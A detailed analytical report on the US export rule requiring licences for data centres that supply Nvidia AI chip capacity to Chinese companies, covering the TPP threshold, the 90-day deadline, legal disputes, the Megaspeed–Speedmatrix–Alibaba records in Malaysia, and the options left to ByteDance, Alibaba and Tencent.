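An applicant calculates the aggregate TPP by adding up the TPP of every chip, according to the licensing instructions that CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces American trade regulations, carried in August 2026. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832 and the limit is 12,000,000, so a data centre can supply up to 757 H100s to a Chinese company without a licence. H100s usually come eight to a server, so 95 full servers would exceed the limit.

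The same calculation for newer chips, using the dense speeds that Nvidia publishes, gives much smaller numbers.

| Nvidia chip | Trillions of operations per second | Bit length | TPP | Chips needed to pass the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 16 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 and H200 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 758 |
| Blackwell, in the GB200 system | 5,000 | 8 | 40,000 | 301 |
| Blackwell Ultra, in the GB300 system | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 | 201 |

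Nvidia sells the last two mainly in racks of 72 chips that work as one machine. A GB300 rack has a TPP of 72 × 60,000 = 4,320,000. Two racks total 8.64 million and three total 12.96 million, so the third rack requires a licence.

Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, which it presented in January 2026, may bring the number down to one. Nvidia lists two speeds for the chip for 4-bit numbers, 35,000 trillion operations a second for training and 50,000 trillion for running finished models. A rack of 72 chips has a TPP of about 10.1 million at the lower speed and 14.4 million at the higher one. Whether operators can rent even one rack to a Chinese company without a licence depends on which speed BIS uses.

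An installation at the threshold is small. Three GB300 racks fit in a large living room and draw about 0.4 megawatts, while 95 H100 servers draw about 1 megawatt. A data centre with 10 megawatts for its servers could run about ten times the threshold in H100s. Companies now commonly plan AI sites of 100 megawatts or more, and a 100-megawatt site filled with GB300 racks would have roughly 200 times the threshold.

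TPP measures speed, so it is an odd way to define a "volume" of computing power. Read literally, the threshold treats a company that rents 1,000 H100s for a weekend the same as one that rents them for a year, although the first can do only a tiny fraction of the work. It is also uncertain whether an operator must add up its Chinese customers' TPP. BIS refers to access for "an entity", and Morrison Foerster to "companies". Three unrelated tenants with 5 million TPP each would exceed the limit only if they were counted together. A cautious operator would add them together until BIS says otherwise.

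### The 90-day deadline

The 90-day period applies to data centres that were already supplying more than the threshold to Chinese companies before BIS published the rule on 19 November 2026. Under section 744.24(b)(3), they have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Stan reported this correctly on the day BIS released the rule, as did EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026), but CyberScoop did not.

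The February deadline does not apply to most cloud providers. A provider without Chinese tenants does not need this licence, and neither does one that supplies a Chinese company with 500 H100s, which is below the threshold. A provider that signed a contract with a Chinese company in October but had not switched on the machines by 19 November was not yet "providing" anything, so it appears to need a licence before it starts. The grace period covers only existing services. If an operator with a large Chinese tenant orders more covered chips for the same building, the seller needs a licence for that shipment immediately.

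Data centres whose Chinese tenants run only commercial recommender systems should not need a licence by February, since BIS's exemption applies to the licence requirement generally. However, Morrison Foerster treats how the exemption and the deadline interact as a separate question, so the answer may not be simple.

An operator that misses the deadline may "face future export restrictions". In its introduction to the rule, BIS says that the operator "must" obtain a licence but does not call continued service after the deadline a violation. This may be because, if the machines were already in place and the tenant was already using them, nothing that happened after 19 November is obviously an export, a reexport or a transfer. BIS can still deny the operator any more American chips, which may be the more serious threat to a company that plans to stay in the business.

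Even an operator that applied at once may not get a decision by the 17 February deadline, because BIS's time limit for deciding applications can run past that date. BIS could solve this by letting applicants continue until it decides, but does not appear to have offered that by early December.

### Is the threshold too low?

The threshold of 12 million TPP looks so low for a modern data centre that almost every AI site would exceed it. Morrison Foerster calls the threshold and how BIS adds up sites "key issues" that companies should consider commenting on before 19 January. The limit equals three racks, and perhaps soon one, so it will catch routine commercial rentals unrelated to weapons or espionage.

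The rack count makes the objection look stronger than it is, because the limit applies to what Chinese companies receive, not to the size of the site. Even the largest data centre in Japan needs no data-centre licence if it has no Chinese customers. The limit is also looser than the rule for sales, which requires a licence for even a single covered chip going to a Chinese company's subsidiary.

BIS says that the rule covers a level of computing power "that can be used for training or running of advanced SI models". Figures from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, provide some evidence for this. The company reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model, then one of the best with openly available weights, in about 2.8 million hours of chip time. It used Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same TPP but slower connections between chips. An installation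 right at the threshold, with 758 of these chips, would need about 3,700 hours, or five months, to do the same. It could therefore have trained a leading model of two years ago, but it would be far too small to train a leading model of late 2026 in a reasonable time.

The limit therefore applies to almost any data centre with a serious Chinese AI customer, which seems to be what BIS intended. The stronger complaint is that the threshold is fixed while chips get faster. It takes 2,404 A100s to reach it, but only 201 GB300s. Unless BIS raises the threshold, it will eventually cover installations that few people would call significant.

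### Can operators know who the user is?

Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks* (2026) describes how hard it can be to trace who owns a customer. No screening tool then on sale could add up the stakes that several restricted parties held in one company. European privacy law and China's law against foreign sanctions may also bar a company from collecting the information BIS wants.

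Parker Poe was writing about BIS's suspended rule on affiliates of restricted companies, which depends on ownership shares. Section 744.24 mostly depends on where the ultimate parent is headquartered, which is easier to establish because an operator can often find it in a company register. The legal obstacles remain, though, and operators must still do some of the harder work of tracing ownership because BIS demands checks on indirect ownership and control.

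Under its January 2026 terms, BIS already approves chip exports to China only if the recipients screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). BIS evidently considers these checks feasible, though that doesn't prove they work.

The threshold makes the task more manageable. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour, renting 758 H100s for a year costs about $13 million. Customers who spend that much usually negotiate contracts and go through credit checks rather than sign up anonymously with a credit card, and an operator can ask for ownership documents at the same time.

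A Chinese company could deliberately conceal its rentals by using four shell companies in different countries, each renting 200 chips, and the operator might have no reason to connect them. The knowledge test protects an operator that investigated honestly and was deceived, but not one that noticed four new customers with the same technical contact and asked no questions. The rule can therefore be fair to operators and still miss a well-organised evader.

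### Were the earlier deployments legal?

The sharpest legal dispute is over the legal status of earlier data centres that Chinese companies used remotely. Morrison Foerster write that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about this in the rule. If BIS believes some of these deployments already needed a licence, operators and their suppliers could face penalties for deals that their lawyers had cleared.

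BIS could base such a claim on the word "for". In its May guidance, it wrote that a licence was necessary when chips were "for" companies with Chinese headquarters, and it used the same word in November to describe the existing law. If a Malaysian provider bought 5,000 chips solely to fulfil a contract with one Beijing company, BIS could argue that the chips were "for" that company from the start, whoever owned them. The old advisory opinions would not necessarily defeat this argument, because they dealt with the supply of computing power. BIS could accept that the rental was not an export but maintain that delivering the chips was an unlicensed export.

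Operators can reasonably reply that BIS describes section 744.24 as a "new control" that establishes "new restrictions", and that it would hardly have needed one if the old requirement already covered rented chips. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* states that before November US export controls did not bar data centres from providing this access. Companies made large investments on that understanding, and BIS did not correct it for years. The reply is strongest for ordinary cloud providers with many customers, but weaker for a provider that existed mainly to hold chips for one Chinese company, since BIS could argue that the provider was a front for the real buyer.

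The guidance of May 2026 gives operators limited protection. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement* reads the guidance's last paragraph to mean that data centres that may have received chips without a valid licence do not have to stop using them for now. This protection matters because American export law can also penalise people who use or service goods they know were exported illegally. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* considers whether the paragraph is a safe harbour and finds "some comfort" in it. Rosenbaum and Levitt point out that BIS never defined "bona fide operators".

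BIS also did not rule out punishing the original sale. It said only that operators need not stop "because of this guidance", and it can withdraw that reassurance by giving notice. An operator that now applies for a data-centre licence has to describe a service it may have provided for years, and may worry that it is giving BIS evidence against itself. BIS could encourage applications by stating that it will not pursue earlier rentals that relied on its published opinions.

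### Did BIS need a new law?

Congress had been working on the same gap. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026. The bill would give BIS explicit power to control foreigners' remote access to American technology through the internet or cloud services. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* attributes its passage partly to a perceived gap in the agency's authority. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists two Republican and two Democratic senators behind the Senate version. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December.

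A company challenging section 744.24 could cite the bill as a sign that Congress thought the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lacked this power. BIS would answer that it is using a different one. The Export Control Reform Act lets it regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers, as BIS notes when it issues other rules, and restrict them by end use. Requiring a licence for a chip that is going to a particular kind of data centre fits that description well.

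BIS's legal case is strongest for new shipments. Requiring a licence for a change of tenant is more debatable, because it treats a new rental contract as a transfer of the hardware. Requiring existing data centres to get a licence to continue an unchanged service is the most open to legal challenge. No legal challenge seems to have become public by early December, and companies that depend on BIS for licences have reasons not to bring one.

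The bill also aims to bring some foreign access to computing power hosted in the United States under export control, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Section 744.24 apparently does not cover such access.

### Processing and enforcing the licences

Nobody outside the government knows how many applications BIS will receive. Even if few data centres supply Chinese companies above the threshold, a single site could generate many applications if one Chinese tenant makes a licence necessary for every later shipment to the building. BIS could avoid this by issuing broad licences that cover a series of deliveries. It must also handle applications for the country licence, and the two groups of applications will overlap in Southeast Asia.

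The licensing instructions that CustomsMobile reproduces already require applicants to state the total TPP of the AI chips they want to send. BIS can easily compare that figure with the threshold and with earlier shipments to the same site. It will find it much harder to judge, from documents the applicant has chosen, whether a tenant is what it says it is or whether it runs only a recommender system.

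Enforcement is harder for rentals than for sales. A smuggled server has to cross a border and leaves invoices and shipping records, and an inspector can count the machines in a building, but a change of tenant leaves no customs record. BIS would normally learn of a new tenant from the operator's own files, an informant or the intelligence agencies, and it needs the local government's cooperation to inspect a data centre abroad.

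A Chinese company might also stay under the limit by renting 750 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. This would work reasonably well for running a finished model, because each site can serve users on its own. It would work badly for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, and connecting the sites would probably make them linked data centres. The rule therefore restricts training more effectively than everyday use, although BIS says it wants to restrict both.

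BIS has the most influence over operators that still need American chips. An operator that hopes to buy Nvidia's next generation has a strong reason to report its tenants honestly, because a single refused licence could leave it with ageing machines. The threat of refusal does little to deter an operator that has all the chips it wants or plans to replace them with Chinese ones. BIS would have to rely on fines or the Entity List against that operator.

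## Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and the servers that served China

Chinese companies can rent Nvidia chips that stay in Malaysia or buy chips diverted to China. Until November 2026, US rules generally allowed the renting but not the diversion. Much of the suspicion about Southeast Asia concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US authorities are investigating for possible diversion. Most of the public evidence, however, is about renting, and it points to the Chinese internet company Alibaba as the customer.

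### Megaspeed's founder and owners

Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident, founded Megaspeed in 2023, according to *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Free Malaysia Today. Nvidia approved the company within four days, and Megaspeed later became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. The business began as a spinoff of 7Road, a Chinese games company, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

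Megaspeed's current ownership is unclear. CNA's *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) calls Huang its controlling shareholder, while AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) describes a company she "once controlled". Megaspeed says she left on 30 August 2025, but she could have left her job without selling her shares. US investigators have been looking into the ownership for more than a year.

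If Megaspeed was run from China, its purchases since November 2023 would have needed a licence under the older rule on sales to Chinese companies, even if no server ever left Malaysia. That rule depends on where a company has its headquarters, so a Chinese founder or shareholder would not be enough to trigger it.

Some US authorities also suspect that Huang worked with Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Much of the attention to Megaspeed comes from that suspicion and from the affair with her that led Nvidia's chief executive to resign briefly, but neither is evidence of where the servers went.

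### What Megaspeed ordered

Reuters reviewed internal Megaspeed records with 110 entries from 2024 and 2025, worth about $13.3 billion. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) explains that this total includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions, so it does not show what the company spent on chips. The same server could count once when a customer pays a deposit and again when Megaspeed orders it.

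Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, placed some of the largest hardware orders. It bought from Aivres Systems, a Californian company with ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker on a US blacklist.

| Speedmatrix's order from Aivres | Value | Price per unit | Nvidia chips (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 249 GB300 modules | $804 million | $3.2 million | 17,900 |
| 2,362 H100 servers | $578 million | $245,000 | 18,900 |
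| 2,248 H200 servers | $547 million | $243,000 | 18,000 |
| 1,088 H100 servers | $265 million | $244,000 | 8,700 |
| 818 H200 servers | about $199 million | $243,000 | 6,500 |

The estimates assume eight chips in each server and 72 in each GB300 module, whose price of $3.2 million suggests a full rack. Including another $136 million of components for the GB300 modules, the orders total about $2.5 billion and 70,000 chips. The chips' combined computing power is nearly 160 times the 12 million TPP at which the data-centre licence now applies.

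The GB300 order is dated July 2025. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list a month earlier, according to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). If Aivres delivered the machines, it seems that a subsidiary could still get Nvidia's newest hardware from a server maker after Nvidia had refused to supply the parent. Reuters could not establish which of the transactions went through, who ultimately used all the equipment, or whether anyone obtained the export licences that some of the deals may have needed.

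One smaller entry looks odd. Megaspeed's Singapore company signed a $42 million supplement for 166 units of the H800, Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market. This may have an innocent explanation, because BIS restricted H800 sales to China in October 2023, which would have left sellers looking for buyers elsewhere.

Megaspeed also planned sites outside Malaysia. Its Thai company agreed to buy parts for 85 racks of GB200 servers due at a Bangkok data centre in April 2025, and another entry lists 625 systems in Indonesia. Chips for either site would now need a country licence.

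### What Alibaba's subsidiary paid for

Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by Alibaba, is the recurring customer in the records. Two entries from March 2025 describe refundable deposits, one of $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules and one of $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Each deposit comes to about $3.45 million per machine, roughly the price of a whole rack. Both entries amend the same agreement, which runs to March 2028, so the deposits may overlap and adding them could double-count the money.

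Some of Apex's contracts also match Speedmatrix's orders from Aivres. Apex had a $445 million agreement for 2,248 computing modules, and Speedmatrix ordered exactly 2,248 H200 servers. A supplementary agreement worth $1.1 billion added 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity, due by 28 February 2026. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. Nvidia's specifications give a GB300 rack 180 petaflops for 16-bit calculations, and

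249 × 180 = 44,820.

That is the number of GB300 modules Speedmatrix ordered in July 2025. Two exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, so Speedmatrix probably ordered these machines with Apex in mind, though this is an inference from the figures.

Older entries look like ordinary rental. In late 2024, Apex had monthly agreements for computing services worth about $14 million to $16 million each. At an illustrative $2 per chip per hour, $15 million a month would rent about 10,000 chips.

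Malaysian company filings also show that Speedmatrix pledged IT and network equipment to Apex under an agreement dated 18 June 2024, according to *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026). Apex could claim the equipment if Speedmatrix failed to meet certain obligations. The pledge was still active on 11 November 2026.

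Culper Research, an American short-seller, had alleged in May that Alibaba may have channelled billions of dollars through Apex to finance Megaspeed's chip purchases. Culper stood to gain if Nvidia's share price fell, so its allegation needs independent support. The deposits provide some, because a customer that puts down the price of a rack before using it is helping to pay for it, even if the money is refundable. But the filings show only the pledge, and Reuters could not confirm which deals went ahead.

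The legal question is whether Apex was renting the machines or, in substance, buying them. On the usual reading of BIS's old opinions, only a purchase would have needed a licence before November. BIS could argue that the chips were "for" Apex from the day Speedmatrix ordered them. Speedmatrix could answer that it kept and ran the machines, and that a creditor with a claim on equipment does not own it. If Speedmatrix had defaulted and Apex had taken the servers, the handover would probably have needed a licence even before November.

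Under the November rule, Aivres would need the country licence to fill these orders because Speedmatrix is a non-American buyer in Malaysia. It would also need the data-centre licence if the machines are for Apex, since the 249 GB300 racks alone have about 90 times the threshold.

### Speedmatrix at the YTL data centre

The New York Times reported in November that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor belonging to YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate. *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) repeats the finding. *Alibaba, Megaspeed's backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the Times also reported that Alibaba had co-founded a laboratory with ties to China's military, and quotes Alibaba's response as "groundless". This denial does not conflict with the Megaspeed records if Alibaba meant only the military link,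 but it is hard to reconcile with them if Alibaba also meant the renting.

The records include a lease that is probably for the same site. In May 2025 Megaspeed's group agreed to lease 96 megawatts of capacity from YTL DC South for seven years for $897 million, with a $300 million bank guarantee. That is about $111 per kilowatt a month, a plausible price for data centre space but far too little to include the chips. YTL was therefore most likely the landlord, with Speedmatrix supplying and running the machines.

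SoyaCincau's *YTL Power denies helping China obtain Nvidia GPUs* (2026) reports that YTL's subsidiary YTL Power denied helping China to obtain Nvidia chips and said it complies with Malaysian law and US trade controls. A landlord can truthfully say this while a tenant runs chips in its building for a Chinese customer. The Times's account concerned who used the chips, which YTL Power's denial doesn't address.

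YTL Power also said the US curbs did not affect its data centres. This claim is harder to accept if the Times was right. If Alibaba was still using more than 12 million TPP at the site on 19 November, somebody must obtain a data-centre licence by 17 February for the service to continue. The claim could still be accurate if Alibaba had already left or cut its use below the threshold.

The size of the YTL lease is also indirect evidence that Megaspeed did not plan to send most of its servers to China, because it would then have had little reason to lease so much space. All the servers that Speedmatrix ordered from Aivres would together draw roughly 100 megawatts, close to what the lease provides. Megaspeed had smaller leases elsewhere in Malaysia and was discussing another 100-megawatt site. It could still have diverted some of the servers, and a lease does not prove that they arrived.

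Nvidia expected its partners to have Chinese customers. It requires them to collect some information about their customers' identities and to keep Chinese business to no more than 49 per cent of their services, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). If the matches between Apex's contracts and the Aivres orders are right, Apex was due to get about half the chips in those orders and 72 per cent of their computing power. In that case, Megaspeed could have broken Nvidia's terms without breaking US law, if the cap applied to it.

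### Did any servers go on to China?

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring picked up what it calls suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales. In June, American agents and Singaporean officials visited Megaspeed and interviewed Huang, and the Justice Department then took over the lead in a criminal investigation. The two departments gave this account in a joint statement on 17 November 2026. They did not disclose what the visit found or allege that any particular server had reached China.

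Commerce paused its inquiry at the Justice Department's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). Nobody had reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia by 11 November, and none appear to have become public by early December. The joint statement also mentions seventeen people charged in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars. It does not connect them to Megaspeed, so the cases are evidence only that prosecutors take diversion seriously.

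Singapore's inquiry is narrower because Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Its police are investigating whether companies made false declarations when they bought servers. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), the clearest official account of the route, companies under investigation bought the servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. The police wanted to know whether anyone then sent them elsewhere, contrary to the companies' declarations.

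In February 2026 the police concluded that they did not have enough evidence that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning. Megaspeed and six other people remain under investigation. None of the six has been in Singapore since the inquiry began in February 2025.

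The two governments describe their cooperation differently. The joint statement describes the June 2025 visit as an enforcement action with Singapore's help. The ministry calls it a voluntary check and says that was how Singapore first learned of American interest in Megaspeed. It also complains that Supermicro, whose records the police wanted, gave limited cooperation, and that repeated requests to the US Justice Department and the FBI have produced little.

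The sellers' records are in the United States, the declarations are in Singapore, and the machines, if they are still there, are in Malaysia. The Malaysian government says it is checking for re-exports and has not cleared anyone. Comparing the sellers' serial numbers with those on the machines in the data centres could settle much of the dispute, but none of the three governments appears to have published such a comparison.

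Bloomberg's report of 28 November comes closest to showing that the hardware was in China. It found that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Huang. If so, someone brought restricted chips into the country, which renting servers in Malaysia cannot explain. But Huang's link to the data centre does not by itself show that Megaspeed supplied the chips.

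Megaspeed says it conducts "legitimate and lawful business" and complies with US export controls. Nvidia says it recently formed a committee to oversee trade compliance and national-security risks, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The same article quotes the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, asking whether Nvidia knew its client and whether it was selling to "pass-through shell companies", questions that forming a committee does not answer.

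The November rule would have affected renting more than diversion. Moving a restricted chip from Malaysia to China without a licence was already against the rules. But the country licence would have let BIS examine the sale before the server reached Malaysia. A buyer who intended to divert the server would presumably have lied on the application, but BIS would have had a named buyer and a stated address to check.

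### The blacklisting of 23 November

BIS added seven companies to the Entity List on 23 November, four days after the November rule took effect. Three are in Singapore (Megaspeed International, Apex and Swiftdata), two are in Malaysia (Speedmatrix and MSFusion), and one is Megaspeed's Thai subsidiary. The seventh, PT Megaspeed International, is Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary. It seemed to be listed under Malaysia, which caused some confusion, and Malaysia's trade ministry pointed out that the company has no presence there.

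In the filing quoted by ChinaTechNews.com, BIS cited a "significant risk" that the seven companies were diverting advanced computing goods or would do so. BIS can make that judgement without proving that diversion took place. A Commerce official told Reuters that the other six companies all had some link to Megaspeed, but BIS has not published what each is supposed to have done.

BIS acted 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and only after Bessent had publicly blamed the Commerce Department for the delay. President Trump defended the commerce secretary, saying he had been careful not to upset China. Given this political context, the late listing does not necessarily mean that investigators had found something new.

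BIS is likely to refuse licences for sales to the listed companies. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the listing was strong enough to stop AI chip sales. BIS had left out a footnote that usually extends such listings to goods made abroad with American technology, and Nvidia's chips are mostly made in Taiwan. A BIS spokesman replied that exporting advanced chips to Megaspeed is now unlawful "even if the chips are produced outside the United States". Officials said the existing chip rules apply worldwide, according to ChinaTechNews.com.

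BIS's argument seems stronger for advanced chips. Any covered chip going to Speedmatrix in Malaysia, or to the listed companies in Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, needs a country licence wherever it was made. McGuire's objection could still matter for less powerful foreign-made hardware, such as some networking equipment.

The listing does not remove Speedmatrix's existing servers or directly order a landlord to evict the company, but Malaysia's investment agency has advised data centres not to host or serve any of the seven. DayOne, a large data-centre operator, cut ties with Speedmatrix after the listing, as Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reported on 3 December. If Speedmatrix sells its servers to another Malaysian operator, the sale will be an in-country transfer and will need its own country licence.

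### Aivres as a supplier

Aivres is based in California, so its purchases of Nvidia's chips are not exports. That may explain how a company with links to a blacklisted Chinese server maker could take orders for about $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. The Megaspeed records cover orders but not deliveries, so they do not show that Aivres exported the machines or that any reached China.

The exemption from the country licence is for American buyers, so it does not cover Aivres's sales to Speedmatrix, even though Aivres has an American address. Neither licence requirement depends on who controls the seller, so the same requirements apply to an Aivres shipment to Johor as to one from Dell. BIS can, however, consider who controls the seller when it reviews an application.

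## ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent: what they lose and what remains open to them

Megaspeed's internal records show in detail what Alibaba planned to rent in Malaysia. Nothing comparable is public about ByteDance, the Beijing company behind TikTok, though it is probably the larger customer in the region. Outsiders have to infer its use of Nvidia chips abroad from the accounts of its landlords and suppliers.

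### What the three companies rent

DayOne, a Singapore data-centre company expanding in Johor, earned 69 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from a single customer. Reuters took that customer to be ByteDance, according to *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상* (황, 2026). *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) reports that DayOne and another operator, Bridge, hold 35 per cent of the capacity of the region's ten largest operators. Both are tied to China mainly through ByteDance.

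These figures cover buildings and rent, so they can't be converted into a number of chips. A landlord such as DayOne mostly charges for space and power, and some of the space may hold ordinary servers that store and deliver TikTok videos.

A chip count is available only for Norway. ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary, Spring, got access to more than 2,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips there through Nscale, a British AI cloud provider, according to a company filing reported in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026). Spring supplied 73 per cent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Each B200 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 36,000, so the combined TPP of 2,000 chips is about six times the threshold for a data-centre licence.

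In 2026, Thailand approved an 842 billion baht ($24.8 billion) project by ByteDance's TikTok, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*. The project will add servers there, but Yicai does not say how many would contain covered chips.

ByteDance has at least three uses for computing power abroad: training models, running them for foreign users and recommending videos. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that ByteDance and Alibaba were training models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Nobody seems to have published how ByteDance divides its capacity among the three uses, which matters a great deal because the November rule exempts commercial recommendation.

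Alibaba's best-documented capacity is the roughly 36,000 chips that Speedmatrix apparently ordered with Alibaba's subsidiary Apex in mind. Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, has disclosed less. Both companies' cloud units have set up data centres in Thailand that sell AI computing to the public. No total for either company's rentals in Southeast Asia appears to be public.

### How much of the region depends on Chinese customers

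Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 per cent of the working data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China, with an upper limit of 63 per cent. She based the estimate on the owners and tenants she could identify, and calculated the upper limit by assuming that every unknown tenant was Chinese.

If both percentages refer to the same total, unknown tenants account for the difference, or 31 per cent of capacity. So many tenants are unknown because companies built only 16 per cent of the region's data centres for their own use. The rest belong to operators that rent out space and often keep their customers' names confidential.

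The true share is probably between the two figures, since the lower one leaves out any Chinese companies among the unknown tenants. Known owners and tenants account for 69 per cent of capacity, including the 32 per cent linked to Chinese companies. As an illustration, if the same proportion of the remaining capacity is Chinese-linked, the total is 32 ÷ 69, or about 46 per cent. The real figure could be higher if Chinese companies tried harder than others to stay anonymous, or lower because journalists and analysts have looked harder for them.

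Even an exact figure would not measure what the November rule affects, because Garcia Herrero counts Chinese owners as well as Chinese tenants and measures data-centre capacity regardless of which machines are installed. Her count can therefore include a hall full of storage servers or a Chinese-owned building whose tenants are all American, neither of which needs a data-centre licence.

### Servers already running

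Data centres that were already supplying ByteDance above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, unless the work is exempt.

A week before the rule took effect, some Chinese AI companies were trying to rent Nvidia capacity abroad because they expected new restrictions, three people told Reuters (*Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, AsiaOne, 2026). These late contracts qualified for the 90-day grace period only if the chips were in use by 19 November.

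Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts on 18 November that everyone would have less advanced computing power "no matter when you actually started leasing or building capacities outside of China" (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*).

Operators also have a commercial reason to drop Chinese tenants, whatever BIS decides. Companies that sell Nvidia's chips have told AI cloud providers that they will not supply them if any of the computing power goes to Chinese companies. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to CNBC, which cited two unnamed people. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that Nvidia itself had asked only for the 49 per cent cap on Chinese business.

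The sellers' condition is much stricter than the law. An operator that stays below the threshold, or has a data-centre licence, might still be unable to buy more servers. CNBC's sources did not say how many sellers had imposed the condition, so some operators may still find a supplier that has not imposed it.

### Servers ordered but not shipped

The 90-day grace period does not cover machines that had not yet shipped on 19 November, and some of those are already going to other customers. According to Stan, thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips have come up for sale since the rule took effect, many of them meant for data centres serving Chinese companies. Asian data centres are also seeking American buyers, who are exempt from the country licence.

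No published report gives the number of these chips that ByteDance, Alibaba or Tencent expected. If a seller sells them to an American buyer instead, the Chinese customer will probably go to the back of the queue, even if BIS later grants a licence.

### Plans for future growth

Alibaba has given the most detail about its plans. Its AI and cloud revenue grew by 53 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, but its chief executive, Eddie Wu, suggested on 19 November that growth could slow to between 30 and 45 per cent before returning to 50 per cent or more by 2028 (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* says that the target for the financial year starting in April "remains" 30 to 45 per cent, which suggests that the target was already in place.

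Alibaba may also scale back its plan for 20 gigawatts of data centres until its own chips are available, according to *Alibaba Cloud* (Sean, 2026). The company still expects to reach its 2030 target of $100 billion in cloud revenue from outside customers.

ByteDance, which is privately owned and holds no public earnings calls, does not appear to have commented on the rule. It would probably have to rent covered chips for its Thai project, because BIS still applies a presumption of denial to Chinese companies seeking to buy them outside China. The Thai provider would then need both licences if it exceeded the threshold.

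### Buying chips for use in China

In January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications to send certain AI chips to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, but the B200 is too powerful to qualify.

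BIS requires the exporter to certify that these sales will not leave American buyers short. The total computing power of any chip model sent to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before export.

ByteDance could therefore hope for a licence to install H200s in Beijing, while BIS would presumably refuse one for the same chips in Johor. That is an odd result if the aim is to keep computing power where the United States can cut it off. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that the January policy helps China develop better models by giving it high-end chips it would not otherwise have.

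Nvidia is the main obstacle to this route for now. According to Chan, the company said by 19 November that it was "no longer shipping" chips including the H200 to China, although the Trump administration had approved some sales. Nvidia has not said whether it will resume. If it does, the H200 would be useful but dated, since a GB300 chip has nearly four times its TPP.

### Using Chinese chips

Alibaba has the clearest alternative because it designs its own chips through its subsidiary T-Head. It is already using them to train the next version of Qwen, its family of AI models, according to Yicai Global. After 2027, Wu expects T-Head to supply the vast majority of Alibaba's new AI chips.

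Accounts of Wu's earnings call differ on how good the chips are now. Ganglani quotes him as saying they "are already capable of fully supporting" the training of even the largest models. Yicai Global reports that he expects them to reach that level by the first quarter of 2027. Alibaba's plan to list T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange also gives Wu a reason to sound confident.

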